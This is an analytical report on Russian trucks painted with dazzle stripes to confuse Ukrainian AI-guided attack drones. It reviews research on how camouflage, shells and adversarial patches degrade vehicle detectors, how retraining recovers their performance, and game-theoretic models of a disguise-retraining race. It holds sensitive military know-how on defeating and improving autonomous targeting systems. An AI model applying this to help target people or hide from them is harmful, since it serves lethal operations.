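Khomenko writes in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* that on 30 May 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported on a KAMAZ, a common Russian military truck, painted in black and white stripes. By 1 June, Newdick had collected several photographs of painted KAMAZ trucks and Urals, another heavy model. Some had roughly straight stripes, and others had swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. In some places the painters seem to have put white directly over the truck's dark green.

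RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might show the pattern already evolving, but they are more likely the work of a different unit or painter. Both designs were in circulation within about two days of the first report, too soon for the second to be a response to a retrained detector.

No one has published a count of the painted trucks. On 4 June, Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* described them as "increasingly appearing", but the article draws mostly on RFE/RL and the same kind of social media pictures. The pictures could show dozens of trucks or a handful.

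### What Russian sources say about the purpose

Several Russian sources say that the paint is meant to confuse drones. The Telegram channel Military Informant wrote that it should prevent drones with AI from identifying targets, according to Charter 97. Another blogger said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet drone, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), also a copy of a France 24 report. The Russian news site www1.ru likewise wrote in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) that the scheme was meant to counter the Hornet's optics.

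None of these reports quotes the Russian defence ministry or anyone who painted a truck, so the bloggers may have been guessing too. Outside experts inferred the same purpose from the circumstances. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, called it "almost certainly" an attempt to complicate drone targeting, because supply vehicles are important targets and both armies increasingly use AI to find them. The inference is reasonable, since bright stripes make a truck easier for people to spot and are hard to explain otherwise.

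The bloggers were also among the first to doubt that the paint would work. The channel Two Majors joked that stripes would help only if the KAMAZ were driving in a herd of zebras. Military Informant thought the paint was unlikely to affect current algorithms, but said that only practical use would show whether it did. Another blogger, Kirill Fedorov, pointed out that it was useless against a manually controlled drone.

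Two Majors also reported that the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok easily recognised the truck and detected its camouflage. This is weak evidence of how well the Hornet would do. Chatbots run on large models in data centres and can take several seconds to analyse a clear photograph. A drone has to process live video on a small onboard computer, often from hundreds of metres away. The test does suggest that a larger model could help Ukrainian developers label pictures of striped trucks.

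### Why the paint might work

The technique takes its name from the dazzle camouflage that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. A submarine crew aiming a torpedo had to estimate a ship's speed, heading and distance, and the patterns made this harder. A Hornet doesn't need such an estimate, because it keeps correcting its course during the dive. Even clear success at sea would therefore be weak evidence that the stripes protect trucks, and it is unclear how well the ships' paint worked. Charter 97 notes that submarines still hit dazzle-painted ships and attacked them more often because they were easier to see.

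The modern argument for dazzle paint is that detectors may not have been trained on it. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, said that if the patterns are missing from the drone's database, they would certainly affect the detector's performance. Neither estimated how large the effect would be.

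Painting stripes on a truck causes a covariate shift but, unlike putting a metal shell over a tank, doesn't change the vehicle's shape. A detector that relies on the long rectangular body, the wheels and the shadow might barely be affected, while one that relies on dark green paint could do much worse.

De Cubber also noted that a model trained on military buses should not extend what it has learned to school buses, which is a reason to keep military detectors narrow. The same applies to trucks, because military and civilian vehicles share the roads that the Hornets patrol. But a model that accepts only trucks very similar to those in its training images is easier to defeat with paint. A detector with one broad truck class may cope better with paint, since civilian trucks come in many colours and often carry large logos, but its operator would then have to decide which trucks are military.

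Distance also limits the paint's effect. The Hornet's lens specifications are not public, but suppose its camera has a 60° field of view and produces frames 1,920 pixels wide. At 400 metres, the frame spans about 460 metres and each pixel covers 24 cm. An 8-metre truck is then 33 pixels long, and a 30 cm stripe is little more than one pixel wide. If the software shrinks the frame to a third of its width, the truck is 11 pixels long and the stripes blur into grey. To the detector, the truck would then look like an ordinary one in an unusual colour. At 100 metres the stripes would be clear, at five pixels each in the full frame, but by then the operator may already have chosen the truck as a target.

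### Why it might not

The simplest objection to the disguise is that, as Humphreys himself said, a human can easily detect it. Newdick concluded that the paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera, because stripes are far more conspicuous than dark green.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the operator. Suppose the software flags 80% of plain trucks but only 50% of striped ones. Of the trucks it misses, an operator watching one drone notices 70% of the plain ones and 90% of the striped ones, which stand out. An operator watching several drones notices only 20% of the plain ones and 30% of the striped ones.

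| Supervision | Plain trucks found | Striped trucks found |
|---|---|---|
| One operator per drone | 80% + 20% × 0.7 = 94% | 50% + 50% × 0.9 = 95% |
| One operator for several drones | 80% + 20% × 0.2 = 84% | 50% + 50% × 0.3 = 65% |
| No operator | 80% | 50% |

When each drone has its own operator, the paint does not protect trucks, even though it makes the software perform much worse. It protects them only when people pay less attention to each feed, so it could become more useful as Ukraine automates more of the search.

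Infrared cameras may also be unaffected. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of RUSI was more cautious, since the outcome also depends on how a drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the heat signature. In sunshine, dark paint gets warmer than white, so faint stripes might appear in a thermal image, but the hot engine would still be visible.

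This objection probably applied to few Hornets when the paint appeared. Shumlianskyi describes two daytime cameras as the standard equipment and says that Russian reports of an experimental thermal camera began only in early spring 2026. Drones with only the standard cameras would have relied on visible-light images, which the paint alters. The paint would stop being useful sooner if Ukraine fitted thermal cameras widely.

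Developers could also train a detector to recognise the stripes. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, so a drone could treat them as hostile by default. The paint would then make them easier to find and tell apart from civilian trucks. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Russian troops could also exploit such a detector by painting stripes on wrecks or civilian trucks.

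### How much retraining the stripes would need

Humphreys estimated that a classifier would need thousands of images of painted vehicles, and added that Russia could then change the pattern and start the cycle again. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had encountered enough of the trucks.

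Even if too few trucks carry the paint to provide thousands of varied photographs, developers may not need to wait for them. They can digitally add stripes to pictures of ordinary trucks they have already labelled, without drawing any new boxes. Adding 20 different patterns to 500 pictures would produce 10,000 training images in an afternoon. Varying the patterns could also prepare the detector for designs that Russian painters haven't tried yet. The artificial images would still need testing against real ones, because computer-generated stripes lack the mud, glare and worn paint of a real truck.

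Newdick notes that developers can train algorithms quickly in a digital environment, but says it is unclear how hard it would be to handle an unlimited number of patterns. The difficulty depends partly on what the detector learns. Every new design could cause trouble if the detector learns each pattern separately, but should matter much less if varied training teaches it to ignore paint and rely on shape.

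### What happened next

Brave1 gave the only direct Ukrainian reply to questions about the paint, telling RFE/RL that both sides keep adapting. It did not say whether the stripes had caused any missed detections or whether anyone had retrained a model because of them.

On 9 June, Altman asked the Azov officer about Russian countermeasures in general. The officer mentioned nets over roads and men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical routes, and said nothing the Russians had tried so far was effective. He added that Ukraine already had answers to the measures it expected next. He did not mention paint, which suggests it wasn't a major problem for his unit at the time. But he had good reason not to admit a weakness, and the first photographs were less than two weeks old.

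In July 2026, the Radionavigation Laboratory, Humphreys's group in Texas, summarised his comments to The Economist in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*. Humphreys repeated that an AI might not recognise a striped truck because such trucks are unlikely to be in its training data. The laboratory expected similar tactics to become common as AI takes over more work from human operators.

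No later report has surfaced on whether the paint spread or disappeared, or whether Ukraine retrained a detector on it. No comparison of hit rates on striped and plain trucks has surfaced either. One Russian Telegram channel gave the Hornet a success rate above 80%, but France 24 reported this before its article on the stripes, and the figure covers the drone's attacks in general.

Video of a Hornet attacking a striped truck would not settle the question either. Azov's published clips show a red square around the target, which could mean that the software recognised the truck or that the operator found it and locked on.

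## Experiments on detectors facing vehicles they were not trained on

Laboratories have published scores for known models on known images, but neither the Ukrainian developers nor the people who wrote about the striped trucks have done so. No published test appears to compare the same tank with and without a cage or a metal shell, but several measure how well models perform on other unfamiliar vehicles, coverings and viewpoints.

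### Untuned models on military footage

In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three public videos of the war in Ukraine and labelled them by function, for example as trucks, armoured personnel carriers or self-propelled artillery. They then tested a vision-language model on the pictures. This kind of model learns from captioned pictures how well an image fits a piece of text. It can classify a vehicle by choosing the class name that fits best, without special training on military vehicles.

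The model correctly classified 81% of the pictures from the first video, 45% from the second and 88% from the third. The team links this spread to video quality and describes the second video as low-quality. The paper doesn't say whether any of the vehicles had cages or other additions. Even if some did, three videos would be too few to separate the effect of a cage from that of poor video quality.

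The test also does not measure whether the model can find vehicles. People had already found and cropped them, so the model only had to name them, and the 289 could not include any vehicle that people had missed in the video.

The team mainly wanted to build a tool that sorts a model's test pictures into groups and describes each group in words, so that developers can see where the model fails. It first tried the tool on a classifier of dog breeds, which scored 90% on clean pictures and 38% after the team added blur, artificial rain and snow, or black areas that hid part of the dog. The tool sorted the damaged pictures into three groups, and its descriptions mostly fitted the damage. On the Ukrainian pictures, the groups largely matched the three videos. The model was 44% accurate on the worst group, but the tool's description of that group didn't mention the poor image quality. Developers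 therefore can't yet rely on a tool like this to reveal that their model fails on tanks under improvised shells.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, in which detectors had to find the vehicles as well as name them. The test covered eight families of public detectors and used 3,316 frames from 80 new videos filmed at military sites in France and Norway. The vehicles included T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-1s and MT-LBs, all of which Russia uses in Ukraine. The videos have never been public, so no detector could have trained on them.

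The best detector had an average precision of 29.3% at an overlap of 0.5, the measure that mAP@50 averages across object classes. On aerial video, the best score was 18.7%. The detectors then received further training on VisDrone, a set of drone images of civilian traffic in Chinese cities. One detector's score on the aerial video rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, the highest in the test, but its score on ground-level video fell from 26.9% to 18.9%. Further training on civilian images can therefore help a detector handle a new viewpoint, but may make it worse at the old one.

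Small objects were the hardest to detect. In aerial images, no detector scored above 10% on them under a stricter measure that averages results across overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. An object counts as small if its area is less than 32 by 32 pixels, which is about the area of a tank 45 pixels long. Some scores were also low because labellers had included the gun barrel in their boxes and detectors sometimes left it out.

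These results can't be compared directly with the Ukrainian ministry's figure of 70%, which looks like recall and describes models trained on Ukraine's own footage. They show how badly a detector can perform on ordinary tanks when the viewpoint, distance and surroundings are new to it. They don't show how much each of these contributed, because all the aerial video came from France and all the ground-level video from Norway. According to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), the standard aerial benchmarks have a similar weakness, in that they show detectors losing accuracy in new regions but can't separate the causes.

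It is also unclear which kind of detector copes best with change. In the test by Liezenga and colleagues, detectors built on transformers, a newer type of neural network, generally did better than the widely used YOLO models. But *COCO-O* (2023), a benchmark of more than 100 detectors, found that transformer-based ones were more vulnerable to natural shifts. The transformers' advantage in the newer test may partly reflect extra training data, although one of the successful transformer models had learned from the same dataset as most of the YOLO models. A performance drop measured on one detector may therefore be larger or smaller on the models that Ukraine uses.

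### One class for every vehicle

Liezenga and colleagues merged cars, trucks and tanks into one class, "vehicle", because the civilian training data had no tanks. Disguises affect a detector less when its classes are this broad. Suppose 100 tanks under metal shells cross the frame, and the detector labels 50 of them "tank", labels 20 "truck" and draws no box around the other 30. Its recall is 50% if only the label "tank" counts as correct, but 70% if any vehicle label does.

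The alert is less informative, as with a "light vehicle" class, and Liezenga and colleagues point out that a person would have to judge how threatening each vehicle is. That may be acceptable for an analyst with a clear picture and time to study it. A drone that attacks without an operator could not use the label "vehicle" to tell a tank from an ambulance.

A broad class may also cover less than its name suggests. Many of the detectors were first trained on a general dataset in which the team counted motorcycles, bicycles, boats and aeroplanes as vehicles. For the extra training on drone images, however, the team dropped the labels for two- and three-wheeled vehicles, so the detectors may have learned to treat motorcycles as background. Anyone who wanted to use such a model against motorcycle assaults would have to put those labels back.

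Merging the classes does not help with the 30 tanks that the detector drew no box around. It also makes a test less informative, because the score would stay the same even if a shell caused the detector to label every tank "truck". Developers can keep the detail by training on narrow classes and also reporting a broad one. If the detector is unsure whether something is a tank or a truck, the operator can still get a "vehicle" alert.

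### Ukrainian academic detectors

In *Detection of military targets from images using deep learning models* (2025), the Ukrainian academics Borovyk, Barmak and Lytvynenko described a system that moves from broad to narrow classes over three levels. The first separates people from military equipment. The second divides the equipment into tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and "other", and the third picks out trucks and rocket launchers from the "other" group. A tank covered by an improvised shell might still count as military equipment at the first level even if the second failed to recognise it as a tank.

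The paper reports that precision, recall and F1, a combined measure of the two, exceed 91% at all levels, but its results for the test images are lower. At the second level, precision averages 88.6%, recall 89.0% and F1 89.8%. At least one of these averages must be wrong, because F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall. The overall precision of 91.4% matches the average of the training and test scores, while the test scores alone average 90.1%.

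Averaging the levels also overstates how well the whole system works, because a vehicle must pass each level in turn. On the test images, average recall was 90.0% at the first level, 89.0% at the second and 92.4% at the third. If the errors are independent and each level was tested only on the objects meant for it, the system would correctly classify about 80% of tanks (0.900 × 0.890) and 74% of trucks (0.900 × 0.890 × 0.924).

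*Розпізнавання і класифікація військової техніки методами комп'ютерного зору* (Антощук, 2025), a third-year student's course paper at the National University of Kyiv-Mohyla Academy, reports lower scores of 69.5% and 72.4% mAP@50 for two models on 14 classes. The student collected 3,299 images from public datasets to recognise vehicles in road-camera video, so the results provide little evidence about recognition from drones.

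Neither paper mentions cages, metal shells or any other improvised addition. Public photographs of Russian tanks could include a few modified ones by chance, but neither paper gives a separate score for them, so both sets of results describe vehicles in general.

The split between training and test images is a further problem. Borovyk and colleagues used 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing, and repeated the split three times. They don't describe any step to keep similar pictures in the same set. Suppose a dataset contains five almost identical frames from each of 1,000 video clips, and 20% of the frames are chosen at random for testing. The chance that all four near-copies of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 600, so almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training data. If the model gets 95% of such frames right but only 60% of new ones, the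 test score will be about 95%.

Repeating the split doesn't help, since each new split has the same fault. The scores will be similar but still too high. The effect could be extreme for modified vehicles. If a dataset's only turtle tank came from one minute of video, a random split would put that tank in both the training and test sets, and the model could get a perfect score for turtle tanks after seeing just one.

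Антощук found duplicate images shared by the training and validation sets. These caused some detections to have a confidence of 1.0, which the paper calls impossible for a fairly trained model, and may also have inflated the reported scores of 69.5% and 72.4%.

*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (Mital, Malzard and colleagues, 2024) used infrared videos of eight kinds of vehicle driving in rough circles. Its detector was trained on vehicles facing within 20° of one line and tested on vehicles facing within 20° of a line at right angles to the first. This split avoided most of the problem with neighbouring frames, so the detector's score of 90.0% mAP@50 is more convincing than the same score on such frames, although the vehicles were unmodified.

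### Vehicles under nets and branches

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing improvised coverings. The TNO-led team trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncovered military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types, then tested it on 190 photographs of uncovered vehicles and 303 of camouflaged ones, all from seven of those types. The camouflaged vehicles were under branches or other foliage in 93 photographs and under netting in 141. In the other 69, they had multi-spectral camouflage, a covering meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor.

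The team also tried to reverse the drop without training the detector on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They used an AI image editor to add camouflage to the existing training photographs, producing 1,080 new images. For comparison, they trained another detector on pictures partly covered by plain black bars. The table gives average scores from three runs, on the strict measure that averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

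| Test photographs | Original training | With black bars | With AI-edited camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered vehicles | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| All camouflaged vehicles | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral camouflage | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

The combined score can be lower than the score for every separate kind of camouflage because mAP ranks all the boxes in a class together instead of averaging the separate scores.

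Camouflage lowered the score by 29.8 points, and training on the edited pictures recovered 13.1 of them, or 44%, without lowering scores on uncovered vehicles. Training with the black bars recovered 5.8 points even though they look nothing like camouflage, presumably because the detector learned to recognise vehicles with parts missing. This suggests that developers could gain some protection against cages and shells before they have any good pictures of them.

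Edited pictures can also lower a detector's score. The editor could not depict multi-spectral camouflage accurately, and its pictures lowered the score for that camouflage from 75.4 to 70.9. The team then tuned the editor on 14 real photographs of such camouflage and used a larger share of edited pictures. That score rose to 79.8, but the score for all camouflaged vehicles was 64.9, lower than with the untuned editor.

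Foliage and nets, which hide edges and break up a vehicle's outline, reduced the detector's performance more than multi-spectral camouflage, which mostly changes the vehicle's surface. By analogy, a metal shell should reduce it more than dazzle paint does. The analogy is loose because the multi-spectral photographs covered only four vehicle types, and none of the photographs showed striped trucks or metal shells.

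The 30-point drop may also be larger than the drop similar nets would cause in a Ukrainian detector. The pictures were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicles were easy to see, and the hard part was telling similar types apart, such as a Leopard 2 and an American M1A2. Confusing those two would not lower the score of a detector with one class for all tanks. But when a vehicle is seen from a drone, a net might also stop the detector from drawing a box at all, which was rarely the problem here. These two differences have opposite effects on the drop, so the 30 points can't be turned into an estimate for the front.

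Another weakness is that the covered and uncovered vehicles were in different photographs. If the camouflaged ones tended to be in forests or partly behind trees, some of the drop came from the surroundings. Finally, the team tested only one detector.

### Learning a vehicle from eight photographs

RFE/RL's expert estimated that a classifier would need thousands of pictures to learn to recognise painted trucks. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) found that a detector can learn a good deal from far fewer. This TNO team also used 15 types of military vehicle, and compared training on 8 real photographs of each type with training on 24. It repeated the comparison after adding 150 pictures of each type that it had rendered from 3D models.

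| Training pictures per vehicle type | mAP@50 | Gain per added real photograph of each type |
|---|---|---|
| 8 real | 62.9 | |
| 24 real | 83.1 | 1.3 points |
| 150 rendered | 26.6 | |
| 150 rendered and 8 real | 77.8 | 6.4 points |
| 150 rendered and 24 real | 87.9 | 0.6 points |

The last column is calculated from the scores. For example, going from 8 to 24 real photographs of each type adds 16 per type and raises the score by 20.2 points, or about 1.3 points for each photograph added per type. There are 15 types, so the gain per single photograph is a fifteenth of that.

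Adding the first eight real photographs of each vehicle type to the rendered pictures improved detection about ten times as much per photograph as adding the next 16. This matters for rare vehicles, since a team with footage of eight different turtle tanks might already be able to recover much of the lost performance.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, discusses why a few real pictures help so much. A model trained on artificial pictures may rely on flaws that exist only in those pictures, and real ones can correct this. The review also cites evidence that detectors trained on real and artificial pictures differ mainly in their last layers, which combine simple features such as edges into whole objects. A few real pictures could therefore change how the model combines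 features it already has. The reviewers consider the question open.

Fokkinga and colleagues also made artificial pictures without 3D models, by tuning an image generator on the same 8 or 24 photographs. Adding 150 generated pictures raised the score from 62.9 to 70.9 with 8 real photographs of each type, but only from 83.1 to 85.9 with 24. Generated pictures were more useful when the team guided the generator with outlines of 3D models, which let them control the viewpoint. Combining 8 real photographs of each type with these guided pictures and the rendered ones gave a score of 82.7, almost the same as 24 real photographs alone.

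Each artificial picture improves a detector much less than a real one does. Stein and colleagues needed about 80 edited pictures for each point of improvement on camouflaged vehicles. Mital and colleagues raised their score from 90.0% to 94.6% by adding 9,000 rendered infrared pictures that showed the vehicles from the missing directions. That is about 2,000 pictures per point, although a score already at 90% has little room to rise. Artificial pictures are cheap to make, so they may still be worth adding.

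The content of the pictures can matter more than their number. After the first round, Mital and colleagues looked for the parts of each picture that led their detector to confuse two vehicles. The hot bonnet of an SUV looked like the hot exhaust of a BTR-70 troop carrier, and so did the engine panel of an anti-aircraft vehicle. They changed the rendered pictures so that the detector would rely less on these hot spots, and the score rose to 96.1% without more pictures. One of the changes made the engine panel much darker than in reality. Hofmeijer and colleagues similarly report that adding variety often helps more than adding realism.

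This result also gives some evidence about shells in thermal video, because the detector had learned to use engine heat. A metal sheet that hides the engine could well cause such a model to make errors. Developers might be able to prepare for this by training on rendered images of tanks with their hot areas covered, but no one has published a test of this. Hofmeijer and colleagues also warn that even very varied training images don't guarantee good results on vehicles that nobody anticipated.

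The experiment does not establish that eight pictures are enough for turtle tanks. Its photographs were mostly close-ups collected separately from the web, whereas many frames from the front show the same vehicle repeatedly, and it appears small. The vehicles were also factory-made, so one T-90 looked much like another, but turtle tanks have no standard design. Finally, the detector was trained on all 15 types at once, which is easier than adding a new type to an existing detector without making it worse at recognising the others.

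### Flagging vehicles the model doesn't know

Retraining can begin sooner if software flags unfamiliar vehicles automatically. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares tools from three open-source libraries that warn when aerial or satellite images differ from the training data. Tools that examine images in groups generally detected these differences better than tools that examine each image alone, but took longer. The single-image tools were only moderately good at detecting them.

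A tool that flags whole images or groups of images is poorly suited to finding one unfamiliar vehicle. A tank that covers 1,000 pixels takes up about 0.05% of a full high-definition frame, so covering it with an improvised shell hardly changes the image. The first snow of the winter changes nearly every pixel, so the tool would probably flag the snow and miss the tank.

A program could instead flag detected objects that don't resemble any known class. But new vehicles are rare, so most flags would be wrong. Suppose a detector draws boxes around 10,000 vehicles in a day, ten of which are of a new kind, and the program flags eight of the ten. If it also flags 5% of the others by mistake, it produces about 500 false flags, and fewer than 2% of all flags are correct. These flags would be useless to a pilot, but a labeller who spent five seconds on each picture could check them all in about 40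 minutes and find eight new examples for the training data. The program would still miss any vehicle that the detector didn't draw a box around.

### Adversarial patches in 2022

Before the striped trucks appeared, much of the research on hiding objects from detectors concerned adversarial patches, which are patterns that an algorithm computes to make a particular detector fail. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) tested 24 of them on drone pictures of cars, vans, trucks and buses. Van Etten added the patches to the pictures digitally, so the study doesn't show how well they would work on a real vehicle in sun and mud.

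Patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 score from 0.55 to 0.38. Van Etten then trained a second detector to find the patches themselves, and it averaged 0.68. From this, the study concluded that patches were 24% easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide (0.68/0.55 = 1.24).

The finding holds for most but not all of the 24 patches. The second detector scored above 0.55 on 19 of them, but only 0.12 and 0.13 on two others. Van Etten attributes the two low scores largely to how different those patches looked from the ten in the detector's training data. A detector trained to find disguises may therefore miss one unlike those it was trained on, just as a vehicle detector may miss an unfamiliar vehicle.

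The study is now mainly of historical interest because its vehicle detector was weak by current standards. The stripes on Russian trucks are unlikely to be patches of this kind, since the patterns varied from truck to truck and seem to have been hand-painted. But the results suggest that developers can use a conspicuous disguise as a cue once they have pictures of it.

### The missing experiment

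To measure what a modification does, researchers would have to film the same vehicles with and without it, and test a detector on both sets of video before and after retraining. That gives four values for recall:

| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bare tanks | a | c |
| The same tanks under shells | b | d |

To measure how much improvised shells affect the old model, subtract its score on tanks covered by them from its score on bare tanks. The improvement from retraining is the retrained model's score on covered tanks minus the old model's score on them. The gap that remains is the difference between the retrained model's scores on bare and covered tanks. If the retrained model scores lower on bare tanks than the old model did, retraining has made it worse at recognising them.

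Stein and colleagues filled in a similar table for camouflage, but they used mAP instead of recall and different photographs in the two rows. Their values were 86.6 for a, 56.8 for b, 87.7 for c and 69.9 for d. The gap shrank from 29.8 points between a and b to 17.8 between c and d.

To test how shells affect detection, a team could film each tank bare and then covered, flying the same drone along the same paths over a training area, at the same heights and in similar light. Reversing the order for half the tanks would keep the weather or fresh track marks from affecting only one set of footage. The team would repeat the flights for each modification, such as a roof grille, a cage, a full shell, cable spikes or paint. Cars and motorcycles replaced armoured vehicles rather than modifying them, so for these the team could film a troop carrier and then a motorcycle driving along the same track.

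The shells in the test must differ from those in the new training data, or the result would show only that the model can remember particular shells. With 20 shells of different designs, the team could retrain the model on ten and test it on the other ten. The team should also retrain a second copy of the model on the same number of new pictures of bare tanks. If both copies improve equally on tanks fitted with shells, the improvement came from additional training or a familiar landscape rather than from the pictures of shells.

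Retraining in steps, for example with 10, 30 and 100 pictures of tanks covered by improvised shells, would show how much each added picture improves detection. The team should record missing bounding boxes, wrong classes and low confidence scores separately. It should also film lookalikes, such as barns, to measure false alerts.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose the old model finds bare tanks on 80 of 100 independent passes and tanks with improvised outer shells on 60 of 100. If the two sets are treated as separate samples, the estimated drop is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. With 400 passes of each kind, the margin falls to about 6 points. Comparing the same tanks with and without shells, on the same paths, should narrow it further.

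A cheaper version could use computer graphics to render the same tank in the same field with and without a shell. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that changing one factor at a time lets researchers attribute a change in performance to that factor, but they add that the conclusions depend on how closely the simulation matches reality. An AI image editor could also add shells to real drone pictures, but Stein and colleagues had to check for pictures in which their editor had enlarged or removed a gun barrel. Researchers would still need to check the results from artificial images against a test on a small number of real tanks.

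Ukraine is well placed to do the full experiment because it has a large collection of drone video as well as captured Russian tanks. Its developers already test at least one model on tanks under nets, according to CSIS. If the test images show different tanks in different places from the images of bare tanks, the comparison has the same weakness as the one by Stein and colleagues.

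## The theory of a race between disguise and retraining

The camouflage experiments tested detectors on a fixed set of disguises. At the front, Russian units can change a disguise once a retrained detector recognises it. Two branches of theory, adversarial classification and strategic classification, study opponents who react this way. Most of their examples involve spam filters, school admissions and the like, so they can't predict a detector's recall on striped trucks. They do help explain when retraining works and when it only prompts another change of disguise.

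### An opponent who reacts

Snow, mud and new cameras also change the images that reach a detector, but these changes don't depend on what it has learned. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that methods for handling such drift are not enough when an opponent chooses the changes in response to the classifier. They gave camouflaged targets in aerial surveillance as an example, although their experiments used spam.

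"Adversarial Classification" describes the problem as a game in which the opponent knows the classifier and looks for the lowest-cost changes that will fool it, called the "minimum cost camouflage". The opponent uses this camouflage only if it costs less than the opponent gains from fooling the classifier. In the main experiment, a spam filter added up the evidence from the words in each email, and a simulated spammer could insert as many as 20 innocent words to push the total below the filter's threshold.

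The filter originally missed 94 of 481 spam emails. Once the spammer added words, it missed all 481. A filter that allowed for the spammer's strategy missed only 93. For every email x′ that arrived, it calculated how likely spam was to look like that after the spammer had changed it:

P_A(x′|spam) = Σ P(x|spam), summed over every original email x that would arrive as x′

A detector built on this principle could treat a metal rectangle in a field as a possible tank before anyone had photographed a turtle tank, because its developers had allowed for crews building metal shells over their tanks. But the developers would need to know which disguises were possible and how much money and effort each one took. The simulated spammer used only one trick at a time, and each side knew everything about the other. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the improved filter still missed 164 emails,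 compared with 408 for the ordinary one.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns, and the game never reached a stable outcome. The spammer used certain innocent words until the retrained filter associated them with spam, dropped them until the next filter learned that they were innocent again, and then resumed using them. Developers who trained only on recent footage could get into a similar cycle. If plain green trucks disappeared from the training data, plain green could eventually become a good disguise.

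*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" then alters an input to get it accepted. The Contestant scores 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost c(x, y) of changing x into y. Turning a rejection into an acceptance is therefore worth 2, and the Contestant makes the change only if c(x, y) < 2. The Jury's best choice is a classifier that anticipates this response. The number of books in a home predicts success at school, but if schools selected pupils on that basis, parents could buy cheap books to get their children in. Dark green paint is likewise a poor cue for recognising military trucks, because it is easy to change.

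Tank crews, unlike the Contestant, care about more than how a detector classifies them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) likewise models an attacker whose aims are not simply the opposite of the defender's. A turtle shell protects against warheads, so crews would probably keep it even if every detector recognised it. Stripes are useful only while they confuse someone, so once an update teaches detectors to recognise them, the painters have a reason to try another pattern or stop. Retraining on shells should therefore stay useful for longer than retraining on paint.

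Russian units also know much less about the detector than these games assume. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge an unrealistic assumption and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it. Secrecy helps the defender, but Hardt and colleagues warn that information can leak and that outsiders can often learn from a classifier's decisions. Russian units can see which trucks come back, but not whether software or a person found the ones that didn't. If operators spot nearly every striped truck that the software misses, Russian losses will reveal little about the software. A drone captured intact could reveal far more if engineers could extract its model and test disguises on it.

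More recent work treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they later receive. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) credits this connection to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, who also gave conditions under which repeated retraining can overcome the opponent's response. According to *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated retraining converges if ε < α/β, where ε measures how strongly the model affects the data, and α and β describe the shape of the error that training minimises.

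In a toy example with α = β = 1, a detector stores only the average brightness of trucks, measured from mid-grey. If painters always choose a brightness half as far from mid-grey on the opposite side, a starting value of 40 leads to −20, 10 and −5, and the race dies down. If they go one and a half times as far, the values become −60 and 90 and keep growing until the painters can only alternate between black and white.

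Even if retraining settles, *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) notes that it may not settle on the best model. Choosing a better one in advance is also hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can find even a local optimum for every strategic classification problem, unless the complexity classes P and PLS turn out to be the same. Modern detectors also don't meet the condition for convergence, because their error has a much more complicated shape. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the race will end.

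An opponent can also cause a concept shift, and *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) covers this case. Soldiers would cause one if they switched to civilian vans because drones were targeting military trucks.

### Steel instead of pixels

Most research on robustness concerns much smaller changes. A typical study lets an attacker alter each colour value in an image by at most ε, often 8 on a scale from 0 to 255:

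|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

Such changes are hardly visible to people but can make a detector fail. Developers can train a model to resist them, and for some models they can prove that no change within the limit will alter the answer. Such a proof does not cover turtle tanks, because a metal shell replaces nearly all the pixels that showed the tank and can change many of them by much more than 8.

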